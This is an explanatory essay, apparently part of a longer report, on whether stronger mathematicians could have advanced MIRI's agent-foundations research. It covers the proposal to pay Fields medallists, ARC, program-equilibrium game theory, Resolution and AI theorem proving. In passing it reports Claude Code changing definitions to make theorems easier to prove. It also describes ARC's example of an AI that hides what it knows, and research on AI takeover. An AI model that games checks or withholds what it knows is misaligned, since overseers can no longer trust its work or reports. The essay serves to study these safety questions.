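Only the top two rows are a named person's account of his own dealings with others. Hassabis recalled telling Tao that AI safety was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, which was then the most famous open problem in mathematics. But Hassabis wanted to assemble the world's best scientists later, once AI was close to becoming dangerous, so he was not recruiting Tao for work in 2022.

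The Open Philanthropy story became more definite as people repeated it. One participant had been told that the grantmaker tried something similar a few years earlier and that it failed. Later in the same discussion, the story was that a group of high-calibre academics had produced useless research. Nobody named the academics or the research.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that MIRI would "absolutely pay" Tao "if he showed up". Whenever he had asked about approaching someone like Tao, his advisers had told him that such people cannot be paid to work on problems that don't interest them. This suggests that he never asked Tao. There is no public record of MIRI making an offer to Tao or any other Fields medallist.

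MIRI usually brought people into theory work through workshops and local study groups, an approach that was also badly suited to leading mathematicians. One critic found that the study group nearest to Tao's office was a six-hour drive away.

### Interest and money

The advisers' objection is plausible. Top mathematicians can already earn more in finance than at a university, and those who stay in academia have mostly decided that they prefer to work on their own problems. The Manhattan Project, which supporters of the proposal often cite as a precedent, did not attract its scientists with high pay either. They had a war to win, an established field of nuclear physics to draw on, and a fairly well-defined engineering task.

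Colbourn replied that someone with no taste for luxury might still want $5 million to fund scholarships or found an institute. He also listed mathematicians who had moved to companies. Abhinav Kumar left academia for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, whose founder, Jim Simons, had hired what amounted to a strong mathematics department. The Chinese technology company Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists. However, Colbourn noted that all four kept working close to their earlier research, so Huawei's success is weak evidence that money can make a medallist change subject.

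Interest seems to have mattered more than money in the cases closest to alignment. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022 after readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment and OpenAI made him an offer. In 2013, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one of MIRI's draft results without being paid.

The clearest case is Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto. In July 2026 he won the Fields Medal, partly for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture in number theory, and then announced that he was going to OpenAI to work on AI safety. Rieger (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, reports that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks the best place to work on it is inside a machine learning lab. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on "omnicidal" futures, in which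 AI kills most or all of humanity.

Tsimerman's move shows that a leading mathematician can change fields, but he was already worried about AI, and nothing public suggests that he moved for the money. He also chose a company that builds large models over an institute for theory. It is too early to tell whether his talent will carry over to safety research. He also faced hostility for the move. Coda Story quoted a mathematics professor who condemned it in crude terms and asked not to be named.

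Progress in AI has probably made such moves easier than they were when MIRI was hiring. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes Tsimerman as someone who loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it, and who now fears for the future of mathematics. If AI systems prove the theorems first, someone like him gives up less by leaving. In the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one participant wrote that droves of academics were considering jobs at AI companies, many without having heard the basic arguments about extinction. The participant saw recruiting them to alignment as a stretch goal and mainly hoped to persuade them not to make AI more capable.

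Tao has shown more interest in using AI for mathematics than in making it safe. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) posted an event on AI and mathematics with Tao and Mark Chen, its chief research officer. But he joined the US president's council of science advisers in 2021, so he does take on work outside his research when he thinks it matters.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky rejected the proposal. He argued that donors could not get great alignment work by giving $5 million each to "legible geniuses" from other subjects, meaning people whose ability outsiders can easily see. Some of his premises are stronger than others.

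#### Quick feedback

Legible geniuses come from fields where people soon find out whether a result is good, and Yudkowsky thought they might do less well without such quick feedback. Talent often fails to transfer between fields, and Colbourn himself mentioned Michael Jordan, the best basketball player of his time, who could not become a top baseball player.

Mathematics only partly fits this premise. A mathematician can usually find out within months whether a proof works, but it may take decades to learn whether a new definition or research programme was worth pursuing. Some LessWrong users therefore preferred Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, to Tao, because Scholze had built his career on bringing order to unsettled areas. Similarly, in agent foundations, Garrabrant and his colleagues could check whether logical induction had the properties they wanted, but nobody can yet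 tell whether it will help make AI safe. The premise therefore gives more reason to doubt that a mathematician would choose the right problems than that they could solve the ones MIRI had already stated.

#### Choice of field

Yudkowsky also criticised these people for choosing a field where others would recognise their genius, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. This is a weak objection, because mathematicians usually choose their field when they are very young, and a choice made at that age reveals little about someone's judgement twenty years later. Tsimerman, for example, began studying mathematics at university at 16. His mother had told him that he didn't have to be a mathematician just because he was good at it, but he told Quanta Magazine that he hadn't taken her very seriously.

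#### A rare ability

Yudkowsky thought that alignment research needs hidden mental "gears" that he could not describe well or teach, and that eminent people probably lack these gears "simply because they're rare". But an ability can be rare in the population and much more common among outstanding mathematicians. He conceded something similar, agreeing that very talented people, especially if they were in their twenties, interested and well read, were more likely than a random person to make core contributions.

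The value of the proposal depends heavily on how much more likely it would make a breakthrough. Suppose donors spent $250 million to hire 50 people at $5 million each, and each person had an independent chance of making a breakthrough.

| Chance of a breakthrough per person | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 5% |
| 1 in 100 | About 39% |

These figures are invented, but they show that someone can accept the premise and still want to try. Even a 5% chance could be worth $250 million to a donor who believes that humanity will otherwise die. Yudkowsky could reject the proposal on these grounds only if the chance were far below 1 in 1,000, and rarity alone doesn't establish that.

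#### Knowing where the difficulty lies

His strongest premise is that newcomers probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties were or be able to tell good work from bad. Donors couldn't tell either unless he evaluated everything for them, which he didn't have the stamina to do. If he was right, 50 brilliant people might spend a year on clever mathematics that had nothing to do with safety, and donors would reward them for it. Colbourn considered this one of the plan's main risks, because research by famous people would attract attention whether or not it was relevant.

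A mathematician who missed the main difficulties in the first few months might still see them later. Yudkowsky himself began by trying to hasten smarter-than-human AI. He claimed in *AGI Ruin* to have worked out the dangers without starting from anyone else's arguments, though a commenter objected that this did not quite fit his earlier account of how he changed his mind. Even if he worked them out alone, doing so took him time.

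Another remark by Yudkowsky in the same list supports the talent-pool explanation. He wrote that in imagined worlds where humanity survives, half the people going into string theory had switched to alignment and "made real progress there". String theorists' brilliance is about as easy to recognize as anyone's. He was thinking of people who chose to switch at the start of their careers, which is consistent with his doubts about paying established stars. But it means he thought ordinary human genius could help with the problem if enough of it arrived early.

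### Could anyone prove him wrong?

Yudkowsky's reply is very hard to refute because it includes a reason to distrust anyone else's judgment. If Tao had taken the money and written a paper that he and several alignment researchers considered a breakthrough, Yudkowsky could have answered that they were unable to tell good work from bad. The reply would also have been consistent with Tao failing.

Yudkowsky wrote that a core researcher must be able to write a list like his *AGI Ruin* without prompting, and that reading it and agreeing was not enough. Nobody who read the published list could then pass that test, but a researcher could also qualify by finding and fixing flaws in his analysis. One reader of *AGI Ruin* thought Yudkowsky's main complaint was that nobody else was adding to the list. The reader admired "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper on how a trained system might acquire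 goals of its own, but guessed that Yudkowsky would see it as a publishable version of something he already knew.

Donors could have avoided the problem by agreeing on a test in advance. A funder could have asked several medallists and several people from MIRI's usual sources to work for the same length of time on some of the open problems that Soares named in 2015, and had judges compare the results without knowing who had produced them. Nobody has run such a trial. It would show whether stronger mathematicians got further on the problems, as the talent-pool explanation predicts, but not whether the problems mattered for safety.

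Yudkowsky would rather have promised large payments for good work once it was done than paid people who might produce some later. Another LessWrong user suggested doing both, with $1 million each for 100 researchers and a $100 million prize for a solution. With a prize, donors don't have to predict who will succeed. But someone still has to recognise good work, so Yudkowsky's objection that donors can't do this applies to prizes too.

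#### Olympiad medals

If his doubts about quick feedback are sound, they apply more strongly to the olympiad medals that MIRI looked for in 2012 than to the Fields Medal. Olympiad contestants soon get their marks, whereas a Fields medallist has at least chosen questions that nobody knew how to answer.

MIRI could partly defend its approach because it meant to teach and test the young people it found, while the proposal was to pay established people in advance. But Colbourn's plan also had a filter, the retreat, and its fellows would have started with far more knowledge. The remaining difference is mostly age. Tao was 46 when Yudkowsky wrote his list, and several people who liked the idea of hiring a genius thought Tao was too old to adopt a new way of thinking.

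### Who would judge the work?

The objection about judgement would apply even if Yudkowsky weren't the only judge. Someone who lacks a skill often can't recognise it in others, so even a rich donor may be unable to buy expertise. Colbourn's answer was to have existing alignment researchers choose the fellows. This would work if those researchers knew what the field needed, but they disagreed about it. If MIRI's hiring was too narrow, a panel of people like its staff might have repeated the mistake with a bigger budget.

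Two LessWrong users argued over whether a mathematician of Tao's rank should have to pass a trial. One found it laughable that a young field with no solutions might decide Tao wasn't a good fit, or that its researchers were too busy to read his work. The other replied that English professors could judge Tao's talent for writing even though he far surpassed them in mathematics, and that alignment researchers could judge his early ideas in the same way.

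English professors can compare a newcomer's writing with a large body of admired work, but alignment researchers have no comparable set of successes, which weakens the analogy. Still, a trial would have cost little compared with the fellowship, since it would have needed only a few experienced people to read one newcomer's work.

### Which skill is missing?

Whether a Fields medallist would have been the right hire depends on what the work requires, and people in the field disagree about that.

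#### Mathematical power or judgement

Supporters of the proposal thought that alignment theory was close enough to existing mathematics and theoretical computer science for great mathematicians to do well at it. One suggested that the best mathematicians might be over a thousand times as productive as an average researcher. Another argued that Tao could also make good models of messy physical situations, citing his blog post on how a boat can sail into the wind or faster than the wind.

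An opponent answered that a lack of mathematical thinking was not holding the field back. The opponent said that people whose ideas Yudkowsky valued tended to have a long-standing curiosity about philosophy and to reason well about unfamiliar subjects, so skill at political forecasting might be a better sign of aptitude for the research than a mathematics medal. A supporter replied that forecasters mostly weigh data and expert opinion, whereas famous mathematicians earned their reputations by inventing new subjects and often held naive political views.

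*What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?* separates two abilities that this argument treats as one. The first is producing ideas, which depends on memory, speed and pattern recognition. The second is maintaining a consistent picture of the world, which lets someone notice when a small detail doesn't fit. The paper places John von Neumann and Tao near the human maximum for the first ability, and Einstein and perhaps Yudkowsky near it for the second. This ranking is based on reputation, and nobody has a test for the second ability.

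The post then considers what would happen if a motivated 20-year-old with Tao's gifts studied with Yudkowsky. Its writer suspected that training could greatly improve the second ability, particularly in people already strong in the first. If so, the best plan would be to recruit the most gifted young mathematicians and teach them the second ability, much as MIRI had intended in 2012. MIRI would then have struggled to attract and train such people, and its failure would be little evidence about human limits. If the second ability is instead innate and very rare, MIRI may have had few better candidates to find.

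#### Wentworth's physicists

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed recruiting from physics. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argued that most of the field works on easy problems, and compared this to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. In his example, a newcomer named Alice works on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves it. Another newcomer, Bob, works on an easy problem, gets results, and receives more funding. Over time, Wentworth argued, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters.

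Wentworth also thought that newcomers flinch from the hard problems because they can't see where to start, whereas physicists, in his experience, see ways in almost at once. He thought the work required about the intelligence and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, though not the credential, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He blamed the shortage of such people on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which mostly brought in fairly typical science and engineering students. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study.

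Recruiting from physics makes some sense, because physicists spend years deciding which mathematics describes a real system and which details they can ignore. Those decisions are central to a theory of agents, but a pure mathematician can often do excellent work without making them. Wentworth's standard is also much lower than a Fields Medal. Thousands of people meet it, so MIRI could have looked for physics postdocs with its ordinary budget.

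Wentworth's evidence is thin, however. He had in mind people like those at ILIAD, an alignment theory conference, who came because they were already interested in such problems. Physicists chosen at random might be less promising. Seeing a foothold on a hard problem also doesn't mean being able to solve it, and he did not show that physicists had solved more of the hard problems than other people. One critical reviewer wrote that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, the mentoring programme, and that his real complaint was that other researchers did not share his taste. An organiser of ILIAD, though flattered, called blanket dismissals of mainstream alignment research silly.

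Wentworth wanted his physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing alignment field, so that they would not pick up its habits and drift back to easy problems. The isolation explanation implies nearly the opposite approach. The two views are compatible only if the new community kept strong ties to physics and mathematics while staying apart from other alignment researchers.

#### Mathematics or science

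A debate in 2025 showed why it is hard to say what training agent foundations researchers need. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) argued that the subject is neither mathematics nor science, because its researchers want to understand something real, agents, but work almost entirely by proving theorems and thinking. Unlike a mathematician, who may study any structure that seems interesting, Altair has to find the structure that describes agents. Altair could not think of an experiment that would help, because powerful agents do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for a test.

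Altair compared this to Alan Turing's work on computation. Turing's 1936 paper defined what a computer can do before anyone had built a modern one, and Altair doubted that Turing had needed experiments to write it. On this view, people already have the information but lack understanding. Altair hoped that agent foundations could make similar progress if it had as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology once did. This fits the explanation that too few people worked on the problems.

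A critic in the comments disputed the comparison, arguing that most elegant mathematics never describes anything in the real world and that people remember Turing and Einstein because they were exceptions. The critic added that computation may have been unusually easy to define. Researchers could also test a theory of agency on humans or current AI models, the critic argued, and if it explained nothing about either, there was little reason to trust it about future AI. Another commenter answered that Galileo's idea of relative motion, information theory and much else began with thought rather than experiment. The critic replied that scientists accepted such ideas about nature only after checking and correcting them against observations.

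Both sides have a point, because pure thought can produce a good concept but can't show that it applies to the systems people build. On Altair's account, MIRI needed someone like Turing, who could find the right definition for a vague idea, and a record of proving hard theorems is only partial evidence of that ability. On the critic's account, it needed people who know how to test theories, including machine learning researchers, whom its theory team mostly lacked.

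Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, arguing that both choose subjects that can't be studied by experiment. Altair replied that the aim was a theory of agency that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This brings Altair closer to the critic, because a team would then need people to test the predictions as well as people to develop the theory. Three months later, *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* described the question of what kind of subject agent foundations is as still unsettled.

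## What happened when people outside MIRI worked on similar problems

Several other groups have worked on problems related to MIRI's, from one professor on leave to Resolution, a large new nonprofit for alignment theory. At MIRI, a dozen or so researchers worked on agent foundations over about ten years. The other groups differ from MIRI in people, money, time and choice of problem all at once, so comparing them with MIRI can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Nobody has given MIRI's problems to a stronger or better-connected team and compared the results.

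| Group | Period | People | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson at OpenAI | 2022–2024 | One computer science professor on leave | An AI company |
| Alignment Research Center | From 2021 | A small team, mostly with training in theoretical computer science or mathematics | Philanthropy |
| Vincent Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon | From 2022 | A professor, students and postdocs | Grants to a university |
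| Vanessa Kosoy's programme | From 2018, at first with MIRI's support | A handful of theorists | Small charitable grants |
| Academic work on bounded rationality | From the 1950s | Economists and computer scientists at many universities | Ordinary research budgets |
| Resolution | From 2026 | 40 to 80 staff planned within two years | A $160 million grant |

### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

In 2022 OpenAI did roughly what supporters of the Terence Tao proposal wanted, and paid an eminent theorist, Scott Aaronson, to think about alignment. Aaronson was known for his work in quantum computing and computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. In *OpenAI!*, he asked what complexity theory could contribute to a principled understanding of how to make an AI do what people want, and said he didn't know the answer. He planned to stay for a year and work with Ilya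 Sutskever, Jan Leike and John Schulman, all senior researchers at the company. By January 2024 he said his leave would last a couple of years (The Texas Orator, 2024).

His best-known result there was a way to watermark the output of a language model, which he discussed with Filan (2023). A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one at random. Aaronson's scheme instead uses a secret key and the last few words to determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the model picks the word with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability.

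Suppose one candidate word has r = 0.9 and another has r = 0.4. If each has a probability of 50%, they score 0.81 and 0.16, so the first wins. If the first has a probability of 10% and the second 90%, they score about 0.35 and 0.36, so the second wins. Over many different keys, each word is chosen exactly as often as its probability, so readers notice nothing. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r, and anyone with the key can detect this in a long enough passage.

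The watermarking work is elegant theory, but it helps people recognise AI text and does not make an AI pursue good goals. Aaronson has described regular calls in which Sutskever praised the watermarking and then asked how to formalise what it would mean for an AI to love humanity. Aaronson said he had little progress to report on questions like that.

Aaronson had the standing and academic contacts that critics say MIRI lacked, but he made little progress on the foundational question and more on a precise, related one. This fits both the ability-ceiling explanation and Yudkowsky's warning that eminent newcomers would do good mathematics that didn't address the main difficulty. It is also only one person's work over two years, and Sutskever's question was much vaguer than those on MIRI's agenda, such as logical uncertainty, where MIRI could at least list what a theory should do.

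### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has done the theoretical work that most resembles MIRI's. Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked with MIRI, founded ARC in 2021 after leading alignment research at OpenAI. Several of its researchers came from the rationalist or effective altruism communities, so its hiring pool overlapped with MIRI's. But ARC has always developed theory for neural networks like the ones companies train, whereas MIRI mostly studied idealised reasoners.

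ARC first worked on how to find out what an AI system knows but does not report. In its example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief may put a photograph in front of a camera, and the AI may have worked this out. But if it learned from human answers, it might report what a person watching the camera would believe. ARC wanted a training method that would produce the honest answer in every case anyone could think of.

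In early 2022 ARC ran an open contest and received 197 proposals in about two months. It awarded $274,000 for promising ideas, but nobody solved the problem. Contestants needed no credentials, so in one way the search was wider than any MIRI ever made. But ARC announced the contest on LessWrong and related forums, where an established logician would probably not have seen it.

Later in 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied how to estimate mathematical quantities from arguments that fall short of proof, a problem close to logical uncertainty. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only when two internal signals are both 1, and each signal is 1 half of the time. If the signals are unrelated, the circuit outputs 1 in 25% of cases. An argument showing that both signals come from the same wire should raise the estimate to 50%. The three researchers looked for one procedure that would respond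 sensibly to every such argument, but did not find one.

ARC hoped to use such a method to estimate how often a trained network would do something disastrous, even if this was too rare to show up in tests. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several ways of estimating the chance of rare outputs from small language models. An approach inspired by ARC's theory did better than random testing, but worse than a direct search for inputs that produce the rare output. ARC has since concentrated on the narrower goal of predicting a network's average output more efficiently than random sampling does. Resolution notes that this research has also produced conjectures in complexity theory, which people from other areas may be able to settle.

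After about five years, ARC has partial results but no general method. Its researchers knew theoretical computer science and machine learning better than MIRI's did, so closer contact with those fields does not seem to be enough for quick success. But ARC's team has been about as small as MIRI's was, so we can't tell from its record whether the problem is too hard or just needs more people.

### Cooperation between programs

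Academics have taken up MIRI's work on the prisoner's dilemma between programs more than most of its other work. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Benya Fallenstein and four colleagues described FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other, because each can prove that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate.

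Löb's theorem, which stopped MIRI's self-modifying program from trusting its successor, then implies that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate. The mathematician Lionel Levine finds the result "deeply surprising" (Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*).

Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon University has studied programs that simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher there, proposed a program that cooperates without simulating its opponent in, for example, 5% of cases. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations lasts 20 steps on average. It ends when one program cooperates without simulating the other, and that move is copied back up the chain. A program that always defects can exploit this one only 5% of the time.

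Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer later worked out which outcomes programs of this kind can sustain, and presented the result at a leading AI conference in 2025. Oesterheld and Conitzer also asked whether people who send AI agents to bargain for them can protect themselves without predicting how the agents will behave. Levine explains that the two researchers look for changes to the agents' options and incentives that leave none of the people they represent worse off. In a simple case, the agents play a game with the same structure as the original, except that a breakdown in bargaining does less harm.

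The lab had what MIRI lacked according to the isolation explanation, including students, referees and colleagues in game theory, and it has steadily produced publishable results. But Oesterheld had previously worked for a research group in the effective altruism movement, so the interest in these questions still came partly from circles close to MIRI. The lab also chose problems that game theorists could recognise, and it did not have to solve the problem of impossible suppositions, the hardest part of MIRI's decision theory.

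### Kosoy's programme after MIRI

Vanessa Kosoy began her learning-theoretic programme while MIRI was supporting her. She continued it at ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, and then at CORAL, a small research group she leads. Her programme relies less on logic than on learning theory, which studies how quickly an agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible.

One of her problems comes directly from agent foundations. An agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains the agent. With Alexander Appel, Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis may describe only part of the world. For example, an agent might believe that every even-numbered digit in a sequence is 0 and assign no probabilities to the odd-numbered digits. It then bets confidently on the even-numbered digits and prepares for the worst case on the others.

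In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published limits on the regret of agents that reason in this way, at one of the main conferences on learning theory. Logical induction offers no useful guarantee of this kind. Kosoy, who had worked with MIRI, thus met the standards of an academic field once she chose problems its members could judge. But she has had even fewer people and less money than MIRI, and her results are a long way from a design for a safe AI system.

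### Older work on limited reasoners

Academics have studied reasoners with limited time and memory since the 1950s, when Herbert Simon argued that people settle for options that are good enough. Levine describes theories of bounded rationality as attempts to improve on the standard model of an agent that can do any calculation. Many of the best results in this field come from studying narrow questions.

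In 1985, Abraham Neyman studied a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times, such as 100. Perfect reasoners defect in the last round, because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and so on back to the start. But if each player is a simple machine with fewer than 100 internal states, it can't count to the last round and defect only then, so cooperation can be stable.

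Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein asked in 1991 what a program should do when its deadline is unknown. Suppose its method needs a time limit set in advance and gives better answers with more time. The program can run the method for one second, then two, four, eight and so on, keeping the last finished answer. If someone interrupts it just before the eight-second run ends, it has used almost 15 seconds and its last finished answer is from the four-second run. To reach an equally good answer, it never needs more than four times as long as a program given the deadline in advance.

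Neither result specifies what a reasoner should believe about a theorem it has not yet proved. Philosophers and logicians had worked on that question for decades, with far more time and better academic connections than MIRI, but none had a method with as many of the desired properties as logical induction. This makes it harder to argue that MIRI's staff were weaker than academic researchers. But only a few academics had worked on the problem at any one time, so their record is weak evidence of what a large field could have done.

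### Mathematicians recruited in 2025 and 2026

Governments and universities have recently begun funding more alignment theory. Some of Resolution's founders previously ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund at the UK AI Security Institute. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds theory as part of its programme on formally verified AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the theorists' job is to widen the range of systems that people can model, write safety requirements for and prove things about. This goal is more practical than MIRI's because it concerns guarantees for particular systems.

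The Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto, and Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, advertised two-year postdoctoral posts. Fellows would study the mathematics of neural networks, such as how particular training data affect a model's behaviour. The salary was CAD 70,000 to 90,000, far less than the $5 million that some people wanted to offer Fields medallists. Applications closed in January 2026, so it is too early to judge the fellows' work. The posts also don't test MIRI's agenda, because they don't cover logical uncertainty, decision theory or self-trust.

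Levine's own invitation comes closer to agent foundations. Each of its main sections ends with an open problem for mathematicians who know nothing about AI safety. The first concerns Löb's theorem, which guarantees a proof of P whenever there is a proof of "if P is provable, then P". If that proof is 1,000 symbols long, how long must the proof of P be? With a good answer, researchers would know how much computation two FairBots need to cooperate.

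#### Are the problems ready for mathematicians?

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes an essay in which a mathematician says that many unsolved problems in AI safety are "substantively mathematical". Participants in the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* were less sure that newcomers could make progress on these problems. One participant thought that many agent foundations problems were either too hard or too poorly defined, and argued that proofs about arbitrary programs are usually intractable because programs are so varied and complicated.

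The same commenter pointed out that the impossible suppositions in decision theory don't correspond to anything in mathematics, so someone has to decide on philosophical grounds what properties they should have. A working mathematician who occasionally thinks about these problems had the same impression.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the logical induction paper, went further and doubted that anyone could direct people to the parts of the problem that matter. He thought that even three times the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to solving it. He suggested that mathematicians work on increasing human intelligence instead. His experience gives his opinion some weight, but he offered several possible reasons for the difficulty, including overconfidence and a lack of intelligence, and said he didn't know which was right.

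Another participant asked whether MIRI's old strategy of turning alignment problems into neat puzzles had ever attracted anyone who would otherwise have stayed away. The record contains little evidence that it attracted eminent mathematicians.

### MIRI's theorists at Resolution

Several members of MIRI's former theory team now have much better support. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in pure mathematics. Murfet and several others came from Timaeus, which applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks and has deliberately reached out to academics.

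Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, granted the new organisation $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain, and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs. The $108 million is about 30 times what MIRI spent in 2018, although most of it will go to other kinds of research.

Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant have joined Resolution's agent foundations team, along with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. They are working on how minds form concepts, when one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says they will continue in the spirit of MIRI's team. Gillen also hopes to use AI to speed up the work, though it is unclear how much this will help.

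Resolution also intends to reduce isolation between research groups. Its founders argue that if groups share their ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, the groups will have few chances to build on each other's work. The founders would rather put researchers from different areas in one organisation, with a large office in Berkeley.

This is close to a test of the isolation explanation, since some of the same people are returning to similar problems with more colleagues from other fields. If they get much further than they did at MIRI, the explanation will look stronger. But they will also have more money and better AI tools, so it may be hard to tell why they got further. The team has not yet announced any results. Gillen thinks its research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers delaying superintelligence a higher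 priority.

### AI systems that prove theorems

AI provides another way to test whether mathematical ability held MIRI back, because a research group can now get much more of it without changing who chooses its questions. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

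However, AI does not solve every well-defined problem cheaply. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved about two of them (3%). If an AI fails at an agent foundations problem after a short attempt, the problem may simply be hard.

#### A result in agent foundations

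At least one group has used such systems on a subject that MIRI helped to develop. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), at ETH Zürich and other institutions, settled an open question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had asked in 2022 what happens when two programs, DupocBot and CupodBot, play each other. DupocBot resembles FairBot but looks only for proofs up to a certain length. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. CupodBot defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates.

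Duclaux and colleagues noticed that swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other. Their proof system treats the two words alike, so the swap also turns any proof into another proof of the same length. So the two programs must make opposite moves when they play each other. DupocBot cooperates only if it has a correct proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it never cooperates with a defector. It must therefore defect while CupodBot cooperates.

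The answer applies to the particular proof system that Duclaux and colleagues chose, while the 2022 paper left the system partly unspecified. An AI agent built on Claude wrote some of their Lean proofs about how pairs of programs behave. They also used AI to check mathematical arguments, but not to propose hypotheses or set the direction of the research. Their paper therefore shows that AI can help with the field's technical work, but it doesn't show that AI can find the main ideas.

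The argument is also short, and a question that stays open for four years before getting such a simple answer may not have received much attention. This is more consistent with too few people having worked on agent foundations than with its problems being beyond human ability.

Other pairs of programs lead to harder mathematics. CupodTrollBot cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, so it will cooperate with DupocBot. To find this out, DupocBot has to prove that CupodTrollBot's search for a proof will fail. Duclaux and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on whether such a proof can be short enough, which is related to a question about proof length that they believe is still open. If an AI answered that question, it would show that more mathematical power can advance at least part of the subject.

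#### What more mathematical power would show

If AI systems solved the precisely stated problems in agent foundations and a useful theory of agents soon followed, MIRI would probably have benefited from stronger mathematicians, as the talent-pool explanation holds. If they solved those problems and researchers still had no such theory, the main constraint would have been choosing the right problems.

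No AI system seems to have replaced logical induction with something more practical yet, or explained how to reason from a mathematical impossibility. This is weak evidence for either view. OpenAI's counterexample to a conjecture by Erdős, which Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the first historically significant proof from an AI model, came only in May 2026. Few people work on agent foundations, and Resolution's team has only recently begun to try AI tools.

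#### Why posing the problem may be harder

According to Quanta Magazine, AI's greatest mathematical successes by August 2026 had come on Erdős's problems. Erdős left thousands of precisely stated questions, so an AI system could start on them at once. Agent foundations has far fewer such questions. As Anthropic (2026) summarised it, First Proof, a test of AI on research-level mathematics, argues that most modern research is about working out what the question is.

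Logical induction requires that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A modern AI system could look for an algorithm that meets this requirement, and a computer could check the proof. But someone first had to think of the requirement, and no proof-checker can confirm that it is the right description of good reasoning.

Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof points to the same limit. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as expecting the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Researchers can test whether a theorem about agents is true, but they have no comparable test of whether its definitions would help keep a real AI system safe.

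In the Manifund proposal *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a mathematician seeks funding to translate alignment theory into Lean, including Kosoy's work and logical induction. The applicant proposes to write the definitions and theorems by hand and let AI supply most of the proofs. Claude Code has sometimes changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, and a proof-checker can't verify that a definition means what its author intended. The applicant also thinks the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs.

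People may also learn very little from a proof. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Even so, mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true. MIRI mainly wanted to become less confused about how agents reason, and a proof that nobody can follow would help much less with that.

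AI systems may also become good at posing problems. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI does not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. But its founders expect machines to be able to learn that judgement, and intend to collect data that would help. Aaronson writes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that 2026 is clearly the last year of mathematics and theoretical computer science in the familiar style.

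While Levine was preparing his invitation to mathematicians, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems for AI safety, and he has put them online. If mathematicians find many of these problems worth solving, a shortage of people who can pose good problems may soon matter much less than it did when MIRI was hiring.
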